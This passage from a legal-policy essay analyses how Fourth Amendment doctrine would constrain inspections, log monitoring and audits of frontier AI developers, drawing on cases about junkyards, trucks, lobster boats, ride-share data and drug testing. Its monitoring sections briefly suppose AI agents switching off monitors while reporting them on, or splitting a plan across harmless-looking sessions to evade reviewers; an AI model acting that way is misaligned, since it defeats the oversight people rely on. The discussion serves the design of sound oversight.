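Giving inspectors the same access as employees would endanger a software company's secrets much more than a plant's, because an engineer's account may open research plans, source code and years of private messages, while a plant worker's badge opens doors. An AI statute should instead let inspectors view specified settings while an employee operates the computer. Under a 1980 legal opinion described by the NRC, plants could require nonresident inspectors to have an escort in vital, radiation and contamination areas, but had to give them immediate unescorted access elsewhere. This is a useful precedent for letting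 a developer insist on an escort near the machines that store model weights.

Two resident inspectors at each of five developers would be a staff of only ten. They would learn how each lab worked and see problems that a visitor would miss. But a permanent presence is hard to describe as limited in time, and engineers would be discussing unreleased research around them. A legislature should start with short visits, which it could reduce later if developers performed well, as the NRC has done for reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports a 38 percent cut in baseline inspection hours from changes adopted in March 2026 and other completed and proposed changes, after 25 years of safe operation under the program.

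Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens resemble AI developers in another way, in that their research can be dangerous even if it never leads to a product. Federal rules require laboratories that work with listed agents, such as the Ebola virus, to register with the government. Inspectors may enter without prior notice and inspect and copy records about the regulated work. Laboratories must keep an inventory and record who enters the areas where they hold the agents. They must also have a system for verifying that their records are authentic.

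An AI law could require a similar inventory, listing every covered model, where it runs and who can change it. Inspectors could compare the list with what is running. Software is harder to count than vials, though, because a developer can start a new copy of a model in another data center within minutes. The power to copy records would need tighter limits, since a record of work with an AI model may contain all of an engineer's reasoning.

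The rules for inspecting drug factories are a model for how inspectors should behave. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, inspectors must show credentials and hand over a written notice before they enter. At prescription-drug plants, they may examine equipment, materials and production records, but not pricing data or most financial, sales, personnel and research data. Before leaving, they give the company a written list of the problems they saw. An AI statute should copy the notice and the list, which take almost no effort and help both sides if the case reaches court. It could also exclude financial and pricing data, but a blanket exclusion for research would prevent inspectors from seeing much of a lab's internal model use.

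The drug statute lets inspectors enter "at reasonable times" and inspect "in a reasonable manner," which is close to the wording that failed in *Barlow's*. The Eighth Circuit nevertheless treated drug manufacturing as closely regulated in *United States v. Jamieson-McKames Pharmaceuticals* (1981) and accepted warrantless inspections. An AI statute cannot safely use such loose language, because AI developers lack the decades of detailed federal regulation that drug makers had by then.

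### Keeping inspections separate from prosecutions

Under *Burger*, a state may address the same problem with both regulation and criminal law. Finding evidence of a crime does not make a proper inspection illegal, and police officers may act as inspectors, partly because many states cannot afford specialists. But the regulatory scheme must have genuine administrative goals, and the majority stressed that nothing suggested the officers had used the inspection as a pretext. In *Dewey*, the Court noted that ordinary warrant rules apply when officials search a business for evidence of crime.

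AI inspections would tempt prosecutors because the same event can be both a safety failure and a possible crime. If a developer's AI agent hacked another company, the safety agency would want to know why the developer's controls failed, while prosecutors would want to know what employees intended. A warrantless inspection could give prosecutors evidence they had no probable cause to seek. The problem is greater where an attorney general both enforces the AI law and prosecutes crimes.

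The statute should therefore place inspectors in a civil agency and give them no power to arrest. Police and prosecutors should not be able to request a visit, choose its date or attend it. The record of the random draw would show that nobody had timed the visit to help a criminal case. Violations should lead mainly to correction orders, civil penalties or suspension of a license. That would give every item on the inspectors' list an administrative consequence, which Brennan thought the search of Burger's yard lacked.

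Inspectors may still report a crime they come across. They can then finish the scheduled visit, but they should stop examining the suspected crime and leave it to officers with a criminal warrant. *Tyler* applies the same rule to fire investigators who suspect arson.

### New York's stricter rule

A state inspectorate must also comply with its own state's constitution, which can protect businesses more than the Fourth Amendment does, as New York's does. In 1992, New York's Court of Appeals departed from federal law in two companion search cases, each decided by four votes to three. *People v. Scott* (Hancock, 1992) held that state officials needed a warrant to enter rural land if the owner had posted "No Trespassing" signs, although the Fourth Amendment did not require one. *People v. Keta* struck down the inspection power that the Supreme Court had upheld in *Burger*.

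In February 1988, five police officers made a random visit to George Keta's vehicle dismantling business in Queens. Unlike Burger, he had his license and permits. Two officers picked parts at random in the yard and found two from stolen cars. His police book lacked the required entries for them. Officers later returned with a search warrant and found about 35 more stolen parts.

Judge Vito Titone, writing for the majority in *Keta*, compared the statute to the writs of assistance, which let colonial officials search any home or business for smuggled goods. He held that the police could not use an administrative inspection solely to find evidence of crime. He also found the regulation too limited, because many ordinary businesses had to register, pay a fee and keep certain books. The statute set no minimum or maximum number of visits and no rules for choosing which yards to inspect. Using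 motor vehicle officials instead of police would not have made the statute constitutional.

The dissenters, led by Judge Joseph Bellacosa, pointed out that car theft in New York had risen by 65.4 percent between 1986 and 1990. They also warned that different state and federal rules would confuse investigators who worked together. Titone answered that serious crime would always exist and could not justify suspending constitutional protection. An AI agency should expect the same answer if it justifies warrantless inspections only by the danger of rogue models.

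*Keta* left room for inspections under a comprehensive program unrelated to criminal enforcement, provided inspectors have either an administrative warrant or rules certain and regular enough to replace one. Judge Troutman's opinion for a unanimous Court of Appeals in *Owner Operator Ind. Drivers Assn. v New York State Dept. of Transp.* (2023) upheld a program of this kind, which allows roadside inspections of the electronic devices that record truck drivers' working hours.

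Several facts in the trucking case would help an AI inspectorate. Regulators had evidence that drivers often falsified the old paper records. The devices collected little data, recording an on-duty truck's location once an hour to within about half a mile. Officers could receive the data without entering the cab. Drivers could still enter a false duty status, but the location data provided a check. Inspections could uncover real administrative violations, and officials could take an offending driver off the road. The court did not require a fixed number of inspections, because trucks run at all hours and officers already needed lawful grounds to stop one.

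But Troutman also required a "long tradition of pervasive government regulation." New York had limited truck drivers' hours for more than 80 years, whereas its frontier AI law does not take effect until January 2027, and that law's registration and reporting duties look much like the ones *Keta* found insufficient. Even if the state passed a detailed licensing law, it might be many years before the court saw a long tradition. A New York AI inspectorate should therefore plan to use administrative warrants, which *Keta* expressly allows. Federal inspectors could visit the same office under a federal statute without meeting the state's stricter rule, because a state constitution does not bind federal officials.

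### A weak clause and its repair

Suppose that Congress has passed a licensing law with detailed operating rules, and a first draft of its inspection clause reads:

> Any agency employee or law enforcement officer may enter a frontier developer's premises at any reasonable time, without a warrant, and inspect all models, systems and records for violations of this Act or any other law. Anyone who refuses entry commits a crime.

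This clause would probably fail even if the court treated developers as closely regulated. It does not limit the number of visits or say who chooses the company. "All models, systems and records" covers nearly everything the developer owns, and "any other law" invites a search for crimes. A better clause would read:

> 1. Agency inspectors may enter, without notice or a warrant, the rooms in a licensed developer's offices where employees operate or monitor covered models. They may not enter a home.
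> 2. Inspectors will visit each developer four to six times a year. An official outside the inspection unit will draw the number and dates at random and keep them secret. Inspectors may return once within 60 days to check whether the developer has corrected a violation.
> 3. A visit may last up to eight hours and must begin between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on a working day. One visit a year may instead begin at night, while the developer's monitoring desk has staff on duty.
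> 4. Inspectors may check only whether: (a) the developer's inventory lists every covered model that is running; (b) required monitoring is on; (c) each agent's permissions match the developer's written approvals; and (d) log entries from the previous 24 hours are complete and unaltered.
> 5. An employee must display the information needed for these checks. Inspectors may record the results, but may not read prompts or outputs, copy model weights or source code, or connect any device.
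> 6. Inspectors must show identification and a copy of this section on arrival, and leave a written list of apparent violations. Until they have recorded the settings in paragraph 4, nobody may announce the visit to other employees or to AI agents, or change those settings except to prevent immediate harm.
> 7. Inspectors may not force entry. If a developer refuses, it must preserve its current settings and the logs described in paragraph 4, and the agency may ask a court to order access to this and later visits. The court must rule within three days and may protect confidential information. It may impose a civil penalty if the refusal had no reasonable basis.
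> 8. Police and prosecutors may not request, schedule or attend a visit. Inspectors may report evidence of a crime, but any further search for such evidence requires a criminal warrant.

Paragraph 7 sacrifices some surprise, because a developer with something to hide could refuse an inspection and contest it in court. The duty to preserve settings reduces what the developer would gain by refusing, and refusing again after a court order would be contempt. The paragraph also gives the agency a fallback if a court decides that AI developers are not closely regulated. The court might still let the agency use the court-order procedure, provided the judge reviewed each visit as strictly as an application for an administrative warrant.

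A New York version would replace "without notice or a warrant" in paragraph 1 with "without notice, under an administrative warrant." It could keep the limits in the other paragraphs, which would also make the warrant easier to get.

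## Continuous monitoring of usage logs

Under the repaired clause above, inspectors would make at most six scheduled visits a year to each developer, of up to eight hours each. They would be present for at most 48 of the year's 8,760 hours, and coding agents may be working at any hour. A regulator might therefore prefer a constant stream of data from the developer's logs, which could show that an agent had switched off a monitor the same night it happened.

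No court appears to have ruled on continuous monitoring of an AI developer's usage logs. The closest cases are about trucks, fishing boats and hired cars. The government has won three of the four main ones, each time in an industry that the court treated as closely regulated.

### Electronic logs in trucks

A federal rule requires electronic devices that record truck drivers' hours. The Seventh Circuit upheld the rule in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2016), and New York's highest court upheld roadside inspection of the devices in 2023.

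The devices take hourly readings on the road. They also record data when the driver turns on the truck or changes duty status, as Bershteyn, Drylewski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants*, a filing for a car service in a later case. Officials see the data only at roadside inspections and when they audit a trucking company.

The court treated trucking as closely regulated, citing congressional records from 1935 about drivers who worked 18 to 20 hours a day. It then applied the three-part test and found the devices necessary, partly because paper logs were widely falsified, sometimes under pressure from employers. It also treated the search as happening when an official examines the data, not when the device records it.

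An AI law could follow the same pattern by requiring developers to keep continuous logs on their own machines and letting officials read parts of them on set occasions. But trucking regulators had decades of evidence of cheating, while an AI agency would have a few incidents from 2026, and a prompt log reveals far more than a record of a driver's hours.

### Charter boats and lobster boats

In *Mexican Gulf Fishing* (2023), the charter-boat case, the Fifth Circuit set aside the government's tracking rule on administrative-law grounds and added that the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment too. The court refused to treat charter fishing as closely regulated, partly because it is often more recreational than commercial. An agency that wants a data feed should therefore get clear authority from the legislature and answer privacy objections when it writes the rule.

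Maine's lobster rule requires the most intensive tracking that a federal appeals court has upheld in these cases. A tracker reports a boat's position once a minute while the boat is moving and every six hours while it is moored or docked, according to Frey, Wright and Dafoe's *Brief in Opposition*, the state's Supreme Court filing. The tracker must stay on even when the owner takes the boat out for personal reasons. An interstate fisheries commission chose the one-minute rate because it lets officials distinguish fishing from travel and estimate how many traps a boat has set. Officials use the data to assess lobster stocks and help protect right whales, which get tangled in fishing lines.

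Five lobstermen sued in January 2024. A trial judge dismissed the case, and only Frank Thompson appealed. The First Circuit ruled against him in *Thompson v. Wilson* on November 18, 2025. Its opinion, which the *Appendix* (2026) to his Supreme Court petition reprints, lists four concessions that narrowed the case:

- Maine conceded that the tracking is a search.
- The lobstermen conceded that lobstering is a closely regulated industry.
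- Both sides agreed that the tracking is an administrative search.
- Both sides agreed that Maine has a substantial interest in regulating the lobster fishery and keeping it viable.

On appeal, Thompson tried to withdraw his concession that lobstering is closely regulated. The court would not let him, so it never decided the question. An AI developer would not concede that its own industry is closely regulated.

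Thompson argued that constant tracking was unreasonable whether or not it passed the three-part test. The court replied that passing the test is what makes a search of a closely regulated business reasonable, so there was nothing further to weigh.

Thompson also argued that Maine did not need so much data, because it could track only boats fishing for lobster in federal waters or collect positions less often. The court answered that the government must show a need to search *without a warrant*. Its method then only has to serve its purpose reasonably and need not be the least intrusive one. Thompson's alternatives were all warrantless searches too. The court added that the data could be skewed if lobstermen reported their own positions or switched the trackers on and off.

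Finally, Thompson argued that the rule amounted to a general warrant, with no real limits on time or scope. The court disagreed, finding the searches "minimally intrusive" and clear in timing and scope (Noyes, 2025, *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats*). The rule also left officials no discretion over whom to track.

The court's view of necessity would help an AI agency, because the agency would not have to justify taking readings every minute rather than every hour. But it would first have to show that it could not rely on warrants, which is difficult for logs that the developer must preserve anyway. The ruling also depended on how little the trackers collect, since a boat's position does not reveal what the crew said or planned.

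Milito and colleagues object that *Burger* allows warrantless inspections but not warrantless surveillance. In *Petitioner's Reply Brief*, Thompson's lawyers (Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues) add that tracking a boat on a personal trip cannot produce data about lobster fishing. They cite *Rush v. Obledo*, in which the Ninth Circuit limited inspections of home daycare centers to the rooms and hours of the business. Their point about personal trips is persuasive, and it matters for AI because *Rush* binds the federal courts in California. A log feed in California should leave out work that the AI law does not regulate, such as helping the company's lawyers draft a lease.

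The Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's case on October 5, 2026. It takes a case only if at least four of the nine justices vote to hear it, and it usually gives no reasons for a refusal. The justices may have agreed with the First Circuit, or they may have preferred to wait for a case with fewer complications. Maine had given them a reason to wait by arguing that Thompson had not raised his main argument, about trespass, in the First Circuit. A refusal sets no precedent because it does not decide who was right. The First Circuit's decision still binds federal trial courts in Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico, but courts elsewhere can disagree with it.

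The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case leaves about 1,200 Maine lobstermen subject to tracking, according to Thompson's lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation. In ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026), the foundation said the wider fight was "far from over."

### Monthly trip records in New York City

New York City's rules for hired cars come closer to full collection of usage logs. Every month, car services must send the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission the date, time and place of each pickup and drop-off, along with the driver's and vehicle's license numbers. The services can give places as addresses or as coordinates accurate to about three feet. The records omit passengers' names. A company that reports late or incompletely can be fined and have its license suspended.

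Wheely, a car service that began operating in New York in March 2026, challenged the rules. On April 10, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the city. She accepted that Wheely had a privacy interest in its trip data but held that the industry was closely regulated and that the rules passed the three-part test. She said that even if the industry were not closely regulated, Wheely could get pre-compliance review by suing under Article 78, New York's procedure for challenging agency decisions. She also rejected claims under the First Amendment and the Stored Communications Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026).

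On appeal, Wheely argues that Article 78 review comes too late. According to Bershteyn and colleagues, a company that objects to a particular demand must first miss the deadline, receive a summons, defend itself before a city tribunal and finish its appeals there. A company that challenges the rules as a whole can sue sooner, but new reports fall due every month while it waits for a ruling. In *Hudson Shore* (2025), the Second Circuit accepted Article 78 review of demands for landlords' records, but those demands were separate and had no deadline. In March 2026, a New York appeals court called the same procedure "toothless" under a law that let officials penalize landlords as soon as they refused to comply.

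Wheely has the stronger argument, and the problem would be worse for a daily log feed. A subpoena usually has one delivery date, which a judge can postpone, but a daily feed has 365 a year. An AI law could solve this by letting the developer challenge the whole feed before it starts. Until the court ruled, the developer would owe no data and no penalties would build up.

Wheely also argues that the data does not match the city's purpose. The city expanded the rules in 2017 to identify tired drivers, and it can calculate how long a trip lasted from the pickup and drop-off times alone. The commission said locations would help it check the records, investigate complaints and support enforcement on the street. Wheely's lawyers reply that none of this requires the exact location of every trip. They cite *Anobile v. Pelligrino* (2002), in which the Second Circuit let officials search barns and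 vehicles at a racetrack but not dormitory rooms.

This argument is hard to reconcile with *Thompson*. The First Circuit did not require Maine to justify how often it collected positions, while Wheely wants a court to ask whether the city needs each kind of data. Drafters of an AI law should prepare for the stricter approach by giving a reason for every item in the feed. For instance, to check whether monitoring was on, an agency needs the time, the name of the system and the monitor's status, but not the engineer's prompt.

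The law should also limit who else may see the data. Wheely's lawyers say the commission has shared trip data with other government authorities 42 times since 2015, including 13 times without a subpoena or warrant.

The Second Circuit briefly paused the rules in April. On May 28 it declined to block them during the appeal but agreed to hear the case on a faster schedule. U.S. Chamber's *Wheely USA Inc v New York* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

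### Compute monitoring

In *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025), Lu considers what the government may require cloud companies to report about customers who train AI models. Lu concludes that measurements of computing, such as how much processing power a customer used, probably have no Fourth Amendment protection, because the customer shares them with the provider in the ordinary course of business. Training data and other contents probably keep their protection, especially if the customer encrypts them and holds the only key.

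Lu also warns that a monitoring law could turn a cloud company into a government agent. A provider that only reports what it already knows would probably remain a private party, but if the law made it search customer data that it would otherwise leave alone, a court might treat the search as a government search.

Lu lists "usage logs" among the records that probably lack protection, but means a cloud provider's records of a customer's computing. A developer's usage logs include what people asked a model and what it answered, which Lu's analysis would treat as contents. A regulator therefore should not rely on Lu's phrase to demand a developer's prompts.

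The argument about measurements also depends on the customer having shared them with another company. A developer with its own data center has not shared them, so the third-party doctrine would not help an agency get even the developer's computing totals. The agency would need a reporting rule or a subpoena, either of which should be easy to defend for such limited figures.

The warning about government agents applies less to internal use, because a developer that logs its own systems is not searching a customer's data. In *Richards*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument from gun dealers about their own cameras. An employee might still make that argument if a law required the developer to search staff conversations for evidence.

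Lu's practical advice applies more directly. Lu recommends that governments ask for objective measurements and use technology that can confirm compliance without revealing the underlying data, but acknowledges that regulators may learn less this way. This is a serious problem for internal use, because an agent needs very little computing power to switch off a monitor.

### What a random sample can find

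An agency that needs to read some logs does not have to read all of them. Suppose that a developer's staff and agents run one million sessions with internal models in a month, and that 1 session in 1,000 breaks a rule. The agency reads 3,000 sessions chosen at random. Each has a 0.999 chance of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

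1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

The agency has a 95 percent chance of finding a violation after reading 0.3 percent of the sessions. For a developer with ten million sessions, the agency would need a sample of about the same size. As a rule of thumb, the number of sessions it needs to read for a 95 percent chance is three divided by the violation rate.

If a sample contains no violations, an inspector can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 sessions broke the rule, but the developer could still have broken it hundreds of times a month.

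Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. If only 10 of the million sessions broke the rule, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 3 percent chance of including at least one of them. The agency could improve its chances by sampling from sessions where violations are more likely. If all 10 violations were among the 20,000 sessions in which an agent had permission to change monitoring, drawing the 3,000 sessions from that group would raise the chance to about 80 percent.

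Repeated sampling makes persistent problems easier to detect. If violations occur in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, one monthly sample has about a 26 percent chance of including a violation, while twelve monthly samples together have a 97 percent chance.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognize every violation they read. If they miss half, the 95 percent chance in the first example falls to 78 percent. Reviewers may also overlook a plan that agents spread across several sessions, each of which looks harmless. Sampling cannot find a session that was never logged, and a monthly sample comes too late to stop an attack in progress.

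The agency should choose which sessions to inspect only after the developer has committed to its logs, so that nobody can know in advance which ones to alter. At the end of each month, the developer would send a digital fingerprint of every session. A million standard-size fingerprints take up about 32 megabytes. The agency would then draw its sample, receive those logs and check them against the fingerprints.

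Reading even a small sample of the logs is a search, since *Chatrie* held that whether a search occurred does not depend on the amount of data. But a sample is much easier to defend as reasonable, particularly if the agency sends a separate demand each month that the developer can contest before complying.

| | Summary statistics | Random sample | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency receives each month | Totals, such as monitor outages and permission changes | Logs of 3,000 sessions | Logs of all one million sessions |
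| Intrusiveness | Low, with no prompts or outputs | Moderate, because the agency reads few sessions but sees them in full | Very high, because the logs show most of what staff and agents did with the models |
| What it can find | Trends and sudden changes | Common violations and errors in the statistics | Rare violations and patterns across sessions |
| What it misses | Anything the developer counts wrongly or hides | Most rare violations and many patterns across sessions | Activity outside the logs and violations that reviewers do not recognize |
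| Likely result in court | Probably lawful as a limited report | Probably lawful if the developer can object first | Probably unlawful |

Statistics and samples work best together. If a developer reports that monitoring never failed in June, but the sample includes three unmonitored sessions from that month, the agency knows the report is wrong and has specific evidence to support a warrant.

Only full collection gives the agency a good chance of finding a single disastrous session, the kind of event frontier AI laws focus on most. But the agency would probably need AI to read a million sessions a month, and its copy of the logs would be a valuable target for thieves. A court would also see a more serious version of the problems that led a judge to block New York City's demand for home-sharing records in *Airbnb*, because these logs contain the company's research.

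### A live signal with little data

Some failures are too urgent to wait for a monthly sample. For these, an AI law could copy Maine's tracker, which sends a small amount of data very often. The developer's software would send the agency a signal once a minute showing whether monitoring and security alerts were working on each covered system. The signal would contain no prompts, outputs or employees' names. It might have exposed, within minutes, both failures that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026.

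The signal would have to come from a system that the monitored agents cannot change. Otherwise, an agent could switch off a monitor and keep reporting that it was on. Engineers sometimes turn monitors off for maintenance, so the developer should be able to mark planned outages in advance. Without that option, the agency would soon start ignoring the alarms.

A court might treat the signal as a limited report, like the bank reports in *Shultz*, or as a search, as Maine conceded its tracking was. Maine also supplied the trackers, which gave challengers a basis for arguing trespass. An AI agency should instead specify what the signal must contain and let the developer build and run the software. If the developer could also challenge the requirement before it took effect, a court would probably uphold the requirement even if it did not treat AI as a closely regulated industry. If the signal had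 an unexplained gap, the agency could subpoena the logs for those minutes.

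## Private auditors, embedded evaluators and consent

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and people acting for it, not private parties. A legislature could therefore have a private firm examine a developer's internal models, and some developers already give outsiders access voluntarily. The Amendment can still apply if the examiner is in effect working for the state, or if officials put too much pressure on the company to consent.

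### When a private search counts as the government's

In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company took papers from a dismissed executive's office and safes, and federal prosecutors later obtained them. The Supreme Court let the prosecutors keep the papers because no federal official had taken part in the seizure.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Ass'n* (1989) is the leading case on when a private party becomes the government's agent. The Federal Railroad Administration had linked alcohol or drugs to at least 21 significant train accidents between 1972 and 1983. It then issued two sets of testing rules. One required railroads to take blood and urine samples from crews after major accidents, and the other allowed railroads to give breath or urine tests in certain cases, such as after a worker broke particular safety rules. Railway unions sued.

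The Court treated both the required and the optional tests as government searches. A railroad that tests its workers because a regulation requires it is plainly acting for the government. The optional tests were a closer question. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that the government had overridden state laws and union contracts that might have prevented them, barred railroads from bargaining away their power to test, and reserved a right to receive some of the results. Workers who refused a test could not stay in their safety jobs. The Court held that this encouragement was enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply.

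The Court still upheld the railroads' tests, by seven votes to two. It found them reasonable without a warrant or suspicion of a particular worker, because an impaired crew can kill people before anyone notices a problem. Likewise, an audit by an agent of the state can be lawful if it is reasonable.

Informal cooperation can also turn a private party into a government agent. The Ninth Circuit considers whether officials knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help them. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee opened a traveler's case hoping for a reward from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had paid him before. The court held that he was acting for the government. An AI agency that quietly asked an auditor to copy one engineer's logs would risk making the auditor its agent too.

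### Illinois's audit duty

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date will have 90 days to comply, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The developer picks and pays the auditor. Under the act the Illinois General Assembly passed, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety.

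The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" to check the developer's compliance, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The act does not mention usage logs, but if a developer promises in its framework that a monitor runs whenever coding agents are working, an auditor could hardly confirm this without looking at some logs. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may forbid notes and copies.

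The state receives much less information than the auditor does. The auditor's report describes any material departures from the act, assesses the developer's internal controls, and explains what kind of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it.

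A developer could argue from *Skinner* that the audit is a government search because the state orders it, sets its subject and receives the results. Illinois could answer that the railroad workers in that case had no say in who tested them, whereas a developer chooses its auditor, controls how the auditor handles its secrets and edits what officials see. *Richards*, the gun-shop case, would help Illinois only a little, because a dealer who films his own shop is not opening his files to an outsider.

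The developer probably has the better argument on whether *Skinner* applies, because the audit is compulsory. Illinois would probably still win because officials receive only a limited report and the auditor's access has a defined purpose. The law firm Akerman expects the three most likely challenges to be based on compelled speech, vagueness and interstate commerce, rather than the Fourth Amendment.

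The act's weak point is that it gives a developer no procedure for challenging an auditor's request that it thinks goes too far. A developer that refuses and ends up without a complete audit risks a civil penalty. The attorney general has to sue to collect it, so a judge would hear the dispute, but only after the refusal. Under *Patel*, the developer should be able to get a ruling before it risks a penalty. Illinois could fix this by letting either side ask a judge to settle the scope of the audit, with no penalty until the judge has ruled.

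According to Akerman, the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that Illinois did not yet have the standards or qualified evaluators that the audits would need. Without standards, each auditor could decide what "reasonably necessary" means, which would make it harder to defend the access as limited.

Officials might also seek the auditor's own files. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Internal Revenue Service demand an accounting firm's working papers on a client's taxes, reasoning that an independent auditor has duties to the public as well as to the client. An Illinois official with subpoena power under another law might try to demand an AI auditor's files in the same way. The developer could respond that *Chatrie* protects logs held by someone else, but its best protection is to ban copying, so that the auditor has few logs to hand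 over.

### Audits that the law orders, encourages or leaves alone

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary audit system in which the government would authorize private bodies to certify developers. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

A voluntary certification system would involve the government less than Illinois's mandate does. Under *Skinner*, government encouragement can be enough to turn a private search into a government search, but the railroad workers in that case lost their safety jobs if they refused testing, whereas a developer that declined certification would keep its current legal position. A court would probably treat the audit as private or consensual, unless the state also demanded the auditor's files.

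Ball's reward is a poor fit for internal use, though, because customers cannot misuse a model they have no access to. A drafter who wanted audits of internal models would have to offer labs something else, such as fewer routine inspections.

An audit that a developer buys without any official involvement is not a government search. Officials may look at what the auditor found and chose to give them. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court let federal agents re-examine a damaged package after Federal Express employees had opened it and found white powder. Officials who search further than the private party did may need a warrant.

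Reforms that make auditors more independent of developers can tie those auditors more closely to the state. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal includes a rating and assignment system to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. If an official body assigned the evaluator, a court would be more likely to treat the evaluation as a government search. A legislature should accept that risk because an evaluator is more useful when the developer cannot choose it, and a right to review would make the search much easier to defend.

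### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears of human extinction, Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could publish key findings about risks, incidents, practices and the access they received, without editorial control from Anthropic. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

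On September 18, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic pays Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

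In October, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate OpenAI's July breach. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on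 the redacted material.

These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. Under the new arrangement, outsiders can learn METR's conclusions but often cannot check the reasons for them. Amodei's promise of no editorial control therefore holds for the main conclusions, but not for much of the evidence.

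*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The last objection is the most important legally, because no frontier AI law requires Anthropic to keep its evaluators, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run two of Anthropic's main rivals, expressed support within hours of the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also describes a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR had already run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But as of early December, no other developer appears to have given outsiders the same standing access.

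The Fourth Amendment would not stop embedded evaluators from reporting a violation to a state on their own initiative, but a confidentiality agreement might. Illinois's whistleblower rules protect certain employees of the developer and probably do not cover an evaluator who works for METR or Accenture. A legislature could extend that protection to outside evaluators without creating any inspection power.

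### What a serious audit needs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that audits should cover a whole company, including its internal models, because harm can arise even if a model never reaches a customer. They rank audits on four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, relies less on a company's own statements and gives auditors more private information. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

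The table shows what would happen if a state made developers give an auditor the access they describe.

| Access | Search question if the state requires it |
|---|---|
| Model internals, such as weights and the calculations inside a running model | Serious, because these are among the company's most valuable secrets; the auditor should examine them in place |
| Records of training, computing and company decisions | Moderate, and similar to a subpoena if the request is specific and the developer can object |
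| Staff interviews | Little, if employees may decline; forcing them to answer would require a subpoena or similar power |
| Reviews after a serious incident | Moderate, but easier to justify because the incident limits the subject |
| Continuous automated monitoring | Serious if it collects prompts and outputs, much less so if it reports only whether safeguards are running |

Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarize information that is too sensitive to share directly. This could protect secrets, but it would not entitle officials to open the logs behind a summary. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known images of child sexual abuse. An investigator then opened the attachments without a warrant, although no Google employee had opened them. The Ninth Circuit held that the investigator had gone beyond Google's private search.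 Some other appeals courts have allowed similar searches, but *Wilson* binds the federal courts in California.

One proposal would create a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit public companies. That board is nominally a private nonprofit, but in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted both sides' view that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. A similar AI body would therefore need legal authority, and probably a review procedure, before it could demand a developer's logs.

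### How consent works

Officials who have valid consent need no warrant, even for a search they could not otherwise make. The government has to prove that the consent was voluntary.

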